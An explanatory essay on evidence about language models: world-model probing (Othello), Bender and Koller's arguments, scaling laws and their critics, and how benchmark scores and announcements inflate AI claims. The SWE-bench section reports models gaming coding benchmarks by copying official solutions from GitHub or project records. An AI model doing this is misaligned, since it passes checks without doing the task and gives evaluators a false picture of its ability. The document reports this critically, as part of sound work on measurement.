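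The researchers trained a small GPT network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4". The network received no rules and no board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

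They then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They used a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict from those numbers whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, but only 1.7% of the time at the best layer of the trained one.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds. So the researchers paused the network partway through its calculation and altered its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated this in the later layers and let the network finish. Its predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. It did just as well on boards that could never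 arise in a real game, so it can't have been relying on memorised positions.

But the probe was itself a small neural network, so it might have computed the board from simpler information about the moves. Simpler probes, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, had been wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network represented discs as "mine" or "yours", swapping the two at every turn, rather than as black or white. When they trained a simple probe to detect "mine" and "yours", it was right about 99.6% of the time at its best layer. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

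But Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. The network probably also uses shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game.

The main result has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar representations of the board in seven language models. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four well-known probing results by measuring how well the input text alone could predict the same property. The input largely explained some of the results. The Othello result clearly survived when pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours", and less clearly when they were labelled black and white.

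The Othello network is in nearly the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus. It did more than memorize replies, and training on form alone gave it a working model of something its data never showed directly. So the claim in "Stochastic Parrots" that there is no model of the world is wrong as a general statement about what such training can produce.

But Othello is an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a conversation about coconuts leaves out nearly everything about them. The network also has no way to connect its squares to a physical board, so it doesn't meet Bender and Koller's definition of understanding. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the experiment in 2023 to support his view that language models build world models and, to some degree, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts his claim for Othello, if "understanding"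 means having and using such a representation, but objects that the label "world model" doesn't justify any broader claim.

### From board games to language

Models trained on ordinary text contain similar traces of the world. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. They also describe networks with much worse models of their world. One, trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But its performance collapsed when researchers added valid but unusual detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. Another network predicted the paths of planets accurately but didn't learn a law of gravity that applied to new problems.

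The difference may lie in the training data. The taxi researchers also tested Othello networks and found that one trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play reaches many odd positions, whereas experts stick to sensible moves, much as taxi drivers stick to sensible routes. Most writing is closer to the taxi rides, since people describe what they find worth describing. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that models trained on such data end up with something like a collection of partly inconsistent sketches. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though most of it comes from small networks or from models that are now several years old.

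In 2025 Anthropic traced the steps by which its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, representations of possible rhyme words for the second line became active at the end of the first. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted a different one, the second line changed to fit. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

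These are a few examples from one model, and the planning extends only to the end of a line. Still, they show that a program can produce one word at a time while already preparing later ones. Piantadosi and Hill guessed in 2022 that models probably did some planning of this kind. This at least partly answers the description of "haphazardly stitching together" words, though choosing a rhyme in advance falls far short of wanting to tell somebody something.

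### Impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky objects on grounds of grammar rather than meaning. In a 2023 essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", he argued that language models can't distinguish human languages from impossible ones. Grammatical rules in human languages depend on how words group into phrases. No known language makes a sentence negative by counting its words and putting "not" at the front if the number is even and at the end if it is odd. Chomsky thinks children are born unable to acquire such a language in the normal way. If a model learns possible and impossible languages equally well, it can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

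In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim by training GPT-2 models on English and on various scrambled versions of it. The models generally did worse as the languages became less natural. Wang and Ma (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, using ordinary English, English with every sentence reversed, and English with the word-counting rule for "not". The table gives GPT-2's average prediction error at the end of training, where lower is better.

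| Training text | English | "Not" placed by word count | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| About 100 million words of varied text | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

The reversed language was harder both times. Reversing a sentence loses no information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in either direction. The gap suggests that GPT-2 learns some kinds of sequence more easily than others. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text strictly in order, showed little difference between the three languages.

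The counting rule is closer to what Chomsky had in mind, and on the larger dataset GPT-2 learned that language about as well as English. This seems to support him, but the position of one "not" hardly affects the average error over a long sentence, so a model could get the rule wrong and still score well. Wang and Ma also trained only one model for each condition, as they acknowledge, so small differences could be chance. The experiments so far count against the claim that language models learn every impossible language as easily as a real one. They don't show that the models have the same preferences as children, and even a model that judged grammar exactly as people do might not know what any sentence meant.

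### What the argument predicts

Bender has since acknowledged that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of meaning, though only thinly. This is consistent with the 2020 paper's claim that a system could learn meaning from additional data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. A captioned photograph links the word "coconut" to what a coconut looks like, but shows little about why anyone would mention one. Software agents that can act on a computer can also link words to the results of their actions. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has received feedback from the world about the word "delete". They know of no study that has tested whether such experience changes a model's internal representations.

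Bender holds that nobody can disprove "stochastic parrot" because she regards it as a description, not a hypothesis. Experiments like the Othello one therefore can't refute it, but the phrase also can't be used to predict what a model will be unable to do. The 2020 paper made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, which was that a system without meaning would be exposed when someone needed real help.

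Bender and Koller also discussed programs that had learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, with no translated examples. If these ever became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested another possibility, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could also say that proving open theorems, which AI systems now do, doesn't require it. Such answers keep the position consistent, but "understanding" then covers less and less of what people want from these systems, and its absence becomes a poor reason to expect them to fail.

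Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, suggests separating competence at tasks from agency, which is roughly whether a system has beliefs and desires of its own. A model can be very good at a task without having a mind like a person's. Bender and Koller's argument is mostly useful on the question of agency, and A's readiness to accept "Cool idea, great job!" still describes well how people respond to chatbots. Forecasting what the next model will be able to do requires evidence about performance, which AI companies have mostly sought by studying the effects of model size.

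## Does making models larger keep making them better?

The argument for scale is older than the evidence about language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps for a while, but that progress then stalls and a simpler method overtakes it once computing power becomes cheap enough.

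People often cite Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of larger language models, but it never mentions them. Sutton recommended search and learning as ways to use computation, and neither requires a program to have more parameters. He chose his own examples, and he conceded that modern image recognition keeps some built-in structure, such as convolution, which looks for the same pattern in every part of an image.

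### A formula for the error

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that prediction error fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data and computation, and they advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on parameters. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models and gave different advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes the error with this formula:

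L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the error −log p averaged over the tokens of a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

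The constants come from fitting the formula to the trained models. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of DeepMind's graphs, found that the published constants fitted it badly, and estimated new ones: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table uses these values to calculate the loss of models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

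| Parameters | Predicted loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.074 | |
| 70 billion | 1.974 | 0.100 |
| 700 billion | 1.929 | 0.045 |
| 7 trillion | 1.909 | 0.020 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before it. DeepMind's models had up to about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows are extrapolations. With the data fixed, no number of parameters would bring the loss below 1.892. Increasing both data and parameters tenfold would lower the 70-billion-parameter model's loss from 1.974 to 1.886, but would take about a hundred times the computation. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), using OpenAI's older scaling laws. Under those laws, the error is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of computation, so halving it takes about a million times more computation.

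A small fall in loss can still matter a great deal. If loss falls by 0.045, the model gives the correct next token about 4.6% more probability on average. This compounds over a passage of 100 tokens, making the whole passage about 90 times as probable. So shrinking improvements in loss don't necessarily mean shrinking improvements in usefulness, and the formula doesn't show whether they do.

The same formula explains why a smaller model can outperform a larger one. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. The researchers calculated that the same amount of computation would produce a better model if it were a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main advice, to increase parameters and data in proportion,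 still held when the results were re-analysed.

That advice assumes developers can always get more text. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) considers what to do when they can't. It finds that when text is limited, the best model size keeps growing with computation, provided developers change the training settings to prevent overfitting. For 5 trillion tokens and about 170,000 times the computation used to train Chinchilla, its scaling law recommends roughly 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule would. This is a long extrapolation, and nobody has trained anything close to such a model.

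None of these laws predicts how well a model will do on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The loss is also harder to forecast than the formula suggests. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), other researchers have had trouble reproducing estimates of the laws, and laws fitted to small models are unreliable.

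### Do abilities appear suddenly?

On some tasks, larger models seemed to acquire abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a prominent example. On sums with long answers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored near zero and the largest did far better.

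Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.50 the success rate is only about one in a thousand, so a test with 100 questions would probably show zero. The rate rises to 0.11 at p = 0.80 and 0.60 at p = 0.95, so gradual improvement in each step looks like a sudden jump in the score.

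They tested this by rescoring the same arithmetic answers by how many digits needed correcting. Under this score, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping suddenly. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They then made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

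This explanation fits many cases, but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that models assigned to the correct answers on MMLU. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results on some tasks fall into two groups, so a smooth average can conceal a jump in individual models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases, but that others show sharp changes even in continuous measures.

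*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes another reply from Wei, that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so steady improvement in its other lines is of little use to the user. Wei added that it is hard to know in advance which gradual measure would predict the all-or-nothing score. Schaeffer and colleagues were largely right that the underlying improvement is gradual, but it can still become useful abruptly, as Wei argued.

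*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims about larger models in a way that helps in judging hype. One is that error falls along a certain curve, which anyone with enough computing power can test. The other is that new abilities will emerge, which can't be proved wrong unless supporters say which abilities they expect and when. In Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's view, supporters don't say this.

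### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) argues that deep learning lacks something that larger models can't supply. He wrote that deep learning finds patterns, so it works best when rough results are good enough and worst on cases unlike its training examples. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

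Marcus objected that OpenAI's scaling laws measured how well models predict words, which isn't the same as comprehension. He added that the laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. Marcus wanted to add explicit symbols and rules to neural networks, and his best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

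A "wall" could mean that the scaling laws have broken down or that they predict only some aspects of a model's performance. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note by the essayist Gwern Branwen, points out that returns to scale have always diminished, as the laws predict, so diminishing returns are news only if they are worse than predicted. Marcus didn't show that they were. He identified the second kind of wall, because his evidence concerned truthfulness and common sense, which the laws had never covered.

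Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That fairly describes its main argument, but the essay also suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Language models have since become far better at the kind of reasoning he thought they lacked. This is partly because developers gave them tools such as calculators and code interpreters, which manipulate symbols by exact rules, and Marcus can fairly count this in his favour. But the model that writes the code and uses the result is still a neural network trained on examples, and its reasoning has improved without the built-in symbolic machinery he had in mind.

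### When bigger costs more than it is worth

Another objection is that large models may be better but aren't always needed. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), reject the common assumptions that increased scale drives better performance and that every interesting problem requires a large model. They argue that benefits tend to level off while costs keep growing. They found that models' computing needs had grown faster than both the amount of memory that $100 buys and the work that the largest supercomputer can do in a day. The consequences they list include energy use and the concentration of power in firms that can pay.

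The claim that scores level off as models grow is the weaker half of this argument, because scores can flatten when a test has too few difficult questions, and because training methods changed soon after the paper appeared. The point about needs has held up well, since a large model's ability to prove a new theorem doesn't show that a hospital needs a model that large to sort its scans.

Colin Raffel, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on emergence, now makes a similar case about chatbots. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), he cites many reports that open-weight models small enough to run on modest consumer hardware are approaching the best closed models of late 2025 in usefulness as coding agents. He suggests that for some tasks the latest models may mainly save users effort. On that evidence, ordinary programming often doesn't require the largest model, though people working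 on the hardest problems still need it.

### Is size losing its predictive power?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, asked whether bigger is always better. She examined laws that select AI models for regulation by how much computation was used to train them. Computation is a poor guide to a model's risk if it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

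Hooker's 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, goes further and argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing rapidly. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from her own lab, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* recounts that she plotted two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models and found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones. She credits techniques that need little extra training computation, such as training on instructions, letting a model write out its reasoning, and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

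Her examples compare models from different years, trained on different data. Llama-3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from 3.5 trillion. Even allowing for this, the formula above predicts a lower loss for Falcon (about 1.93) than for Llama-3 (about 2.02). Llama-3 nevertheless did better, so something the formula leaves out must have helped it, presumably better data and training methods. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that scaling only works with the right data, architecture and training procedure. Hooker is therefore right that nobody can rank models by counting parameters. But the formula suggests that Meta's methods would have worked even better in a larger model, and her examples don't show otherwise. Distillation also complicates her case, because somebody has to train the large model first.

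### Where the gains came from

Events in 2025 seemed to favour the critics. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a very large model, even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this as a sign that more scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value. GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, used less training computation, according to *AI software progress*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI chose this because it didn't have enough computing power to train a much larger model and also run it and experiment with it, and because it could release a better product sooner by spending on reasoning.

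Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the attempts that pass an automatic check. In 2024, OpenAI reported that the scores of o1, its first such model, on a mathematics competition rose both with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer. These gains came from learning and search, much as Sutton recommended, and did not require a larger network.

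In 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warned that there may not have been the same acceleration in other kinds of work. Progress on another test, which bars outside tools, hadn't accelerated in the same way, though there was too little early data to be sure.

Researchers disagree about how much of this gain will be cheap to repeat. Ord has argued that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer reasoning productive, so users pay for the improvement again with every answer. Epoch AI replied that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little public data on reinforcement learning. It agreed that longer reasoning is often cheaper for problems a model can already solve with enough attempts, but added that training can also enable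 a model to solve new problems. Hooker described these techniques as needing little computation, which is no longer true at the leading companies. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that carrying out this later stage of training in full is rapidly becoming too expensive for most groups, much as the first stage did in early 2023.

Then pretraining, the first stage, sped up too. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures aren't comparable with the table above, because OpenAI measured them on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about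 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reasonably took the data as evidence against a plateau.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from this first stage. His figures fit that view but don't establish it, because the stages improved together. A better test would be to apply the newest reinforcement learning to GPT-4's original network and see how capable it becomes. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, has published the company's own falling loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

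OpenAI's curve also plots loss against release date rather than model size, so it can't show how much of the fall came from larger models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at the AI testing organization METR who thinks that using computation more efficiently has been a very large part of the acceleration. These efficiency gains had been large for years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates that imply the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

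Patel and Han (2026) made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of better data from that of better models and training methods, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public dataset from each year, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. "Stochastic Parrots" had urged researchers to choose their data carefully, mainly to avoid harm, and these results suggest that careful selection also improves performance.

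But training these models took at most about a sixty-thousandth of the computation used to train Chinchilla. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little or not at all in small models and much more in large ones. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much new methods help. It also did not cover reinforcement learning, and no public study measures how much of the leading models' progress came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and the first stage of training.

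Sutton's claim has held up best. Developers now use far more computation for both training and reasoning, and models have improved as they did so. Chinchilla's win over the larger Gopher had already weakened the cruder claim that a developer need only add parameters, and the withdrawal of GPT-4.5 weakened it further. Hooker is right that size alone is a poor guide to ability, and Varoquaux and colleagues are right that many uses don't need the largest models, but neither point shows that scale has stopped helping at the frontier. Marcus was wrong if he meant that deep learning was about to stall. His narrower claim, that better word prediction wouldn't by itself produce reliable reasoning, is more defensible, since every leading company added other kinds of training, though none of these companies has shown what word prediction alone could have achieved with the same money.

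## How do claims about AI come to exceed the evidence?

Companies generally advertise what a model can do rather than its prediction error. These claims usually start as test scores. Researchers describe the scores in a paper, a company describes the paper in an announcement, and journalists describe the announcement. The claim can become stronger at each step, even if nobody lies.

### Tests that stand for too much

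In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Bender, Hanna and two colleagues objected to using a single dataset to measure a general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, of Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and her colleagues argued that any dataset, like the museum, is a limited collection that somebody gathered for a purpose.

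One of their examples was ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers long treated as the test of whether a program could recognise objects. Its makers took the categories from an existing database of English words, and about 120 of the 1,000 categories in the usual version are breeds of dog. A high score shows that a program can sort photographs into those categories. The scores alone can't show whether the test also measures seeing in general, which is a question of construct validity and takes a separate experiment to answer. Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google ran one in 2019 and found that networks with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better on 12 other sets of images, so a narrow test can indicate more than it directly measures.

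How good a score looks also depends on who it is compared with. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US test for entering the legal profession, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 got 298 points out of 400, and the pass mark in Illinois is 266. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) examined the comparison group. The 90th percentile matched a February sitting in Illinois, and many people who take the exam in February failed it in July. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

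| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | |
| July candidates, Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez also questioned the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. Even if his criticism is right, GPT-4 passed the exam, and its score of 298 was remarkable for a program in 2023. But most people who heard "top 10%" probably assumed the comparison was with lawyers. Compared with people who had qualified as lawyers, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at essays. Exam questions also supply all the facts, so even this comparison is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would advise clients.

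### When the answers leak

A score can also mislead because of leakage, which occurs when a model gets information during development that it wouldn't have in real use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. They also re-examined studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one study, the researchers had filled gaps in their data using the training and test sets together, so the filled-in values contained hints about the answers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors like this, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any of the studies. Their survey started from papers in which somebody had already found a mistake, so it can't show how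 common leakage is.

Contamination is the form of leakage that matters most for language models. It was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of programming ability.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a real repair to a public software project. The model receives the code from before the repair and a description of the fault, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the leading score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations.

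OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. In one, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

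OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, apparently because it had seen the software's release notes.

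Bad tests make a model's score too low, and memorised answers make it too high. OpenAI's percentage works out at about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The leading score of 80.9% could therefore have come from a model able to solve nearly every sound problem, or from a weaker one that had memorised answers. Since the score couldn't distinguish between them, OpenAI was right to stop reporting it.

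Other researchers have tried to measure how much memory helped. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the problems for every model it examined, though this includes cases where a model recalled only which file needed changing. Models recalled the actual fix or the tests for at least 18% of the problems. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated problems from the results of the ten leading entries, their scores fell by up to 11.8%, and by more than 20% on problems that would take a person one to four hours. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) is more cautious, noting that models may find the right file more often in SWE-bench Verified because reviewers had picked problems with clear descriptions. It also confirmed fewer incidents of contamination than the general exposure suggests. Memory clearly raised the scores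 but probably doesn't account for most of them.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, built by the data company Scale AI. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because it judged about 30% of the problems to be broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one of them specified a single space, but its hidden test required two. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

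Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems. They report that one leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 problems it solved, and that only 237 of those successes held up when they blocked the site. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the repaired test with internet access closed. Some of that success may be recall, because blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. Even so, the broken problems had been hiding models' ability as well as exaggerating it.

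This counts against a common sceptical argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats the lower scores on SWE-Bench Pro as a sign of how models perform when they can't rely on contaminated data, though it concedes that the newer problems were also harder. The gap in scores closed within months. A flawed benchmark should make people less certain about a model's ability, but people on both sides have been quick to treat the flaws as evidence that the ability is high or low.

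### The wording of papers

Researchers can overstate even a sound result when they write it up. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who work in the field, described four habits they thought were spreading. Researchers presented guesses as explanations, added mathematics that impressed readers without supporting the main claim, and gave technical ideas names with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "thought vectors". They also credited new designs with improvements that came from tuning the settings more carefully. Lipton and Steinhardt cited a study by Gábor Melis and colleagues, in which an old type of network beat several newer ones once all of them were tuned with the same care. Steinhardt admitted that one of his own papers included a theorem with little bearing on its method.

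Suggestive words are hard to regulate because they can be technically accurate. Thais complains that DeepMind described a Go-playing program as working "without human knowledge", although people had designed it. The researchers meant, correctly, that it had learned from the rules alone, with no records of human games. But a reader who didn't know that earlier programs had studied human games could easily take the phrase to mean more.

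James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure exaggeration. They had eight language models pick out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers from two leading machine learning conferences. The models then looked for supporting evidence in the rest of each paper and scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). As a demonstration, the researchers worded one finding, that training makes a network's representations converge at a certain point, in several ways. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the evidence consisted of observations, while one beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

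Two people with doctoral-level training rated 30 of the claims as a check. Their agreement with the models was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models could also read the papers' peer reviews, their ratings became slightly harsher, by 0.028 on average. These results suggest that the method detects some real exaggeration, but the check was small, and *RIGOURATE* gives no overall figure for how many claims in the field are exaggerated. The tool also compares a claim only with evidence in the same paper, so it would not flag a modest report of an excellent score on a contaminated test.

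### Demonstrations and announcements

Companies then describe the research to people who will not read it. In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and other technical texts. On the model's website, Meta promised that it could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. The accompanying paper reported good results on tests such as recalling equations, where Galactica scored 68.2% and GPT-3 scored 49.0%, but these results did not show that an article written by Galactica would be true.

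Users soon got Meta's Galactica model to write an article on the history of bears in space and to attribute invented papers to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied sarcastically that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

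LeCun had a point about the bears, since the site warned that the model could make things up. But that doesn't apply to Black's questions, which were exactly what a scientist would use such a tool for. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT with the same weakness and kept it online. OpenAI presented it as a general chatbot still under study, whereas Meta had presented its model as a source of scientific knowledge.

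eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how another claim became stronger within a few days in October 2025. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks which ones are open. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said the problems had been open for decades.

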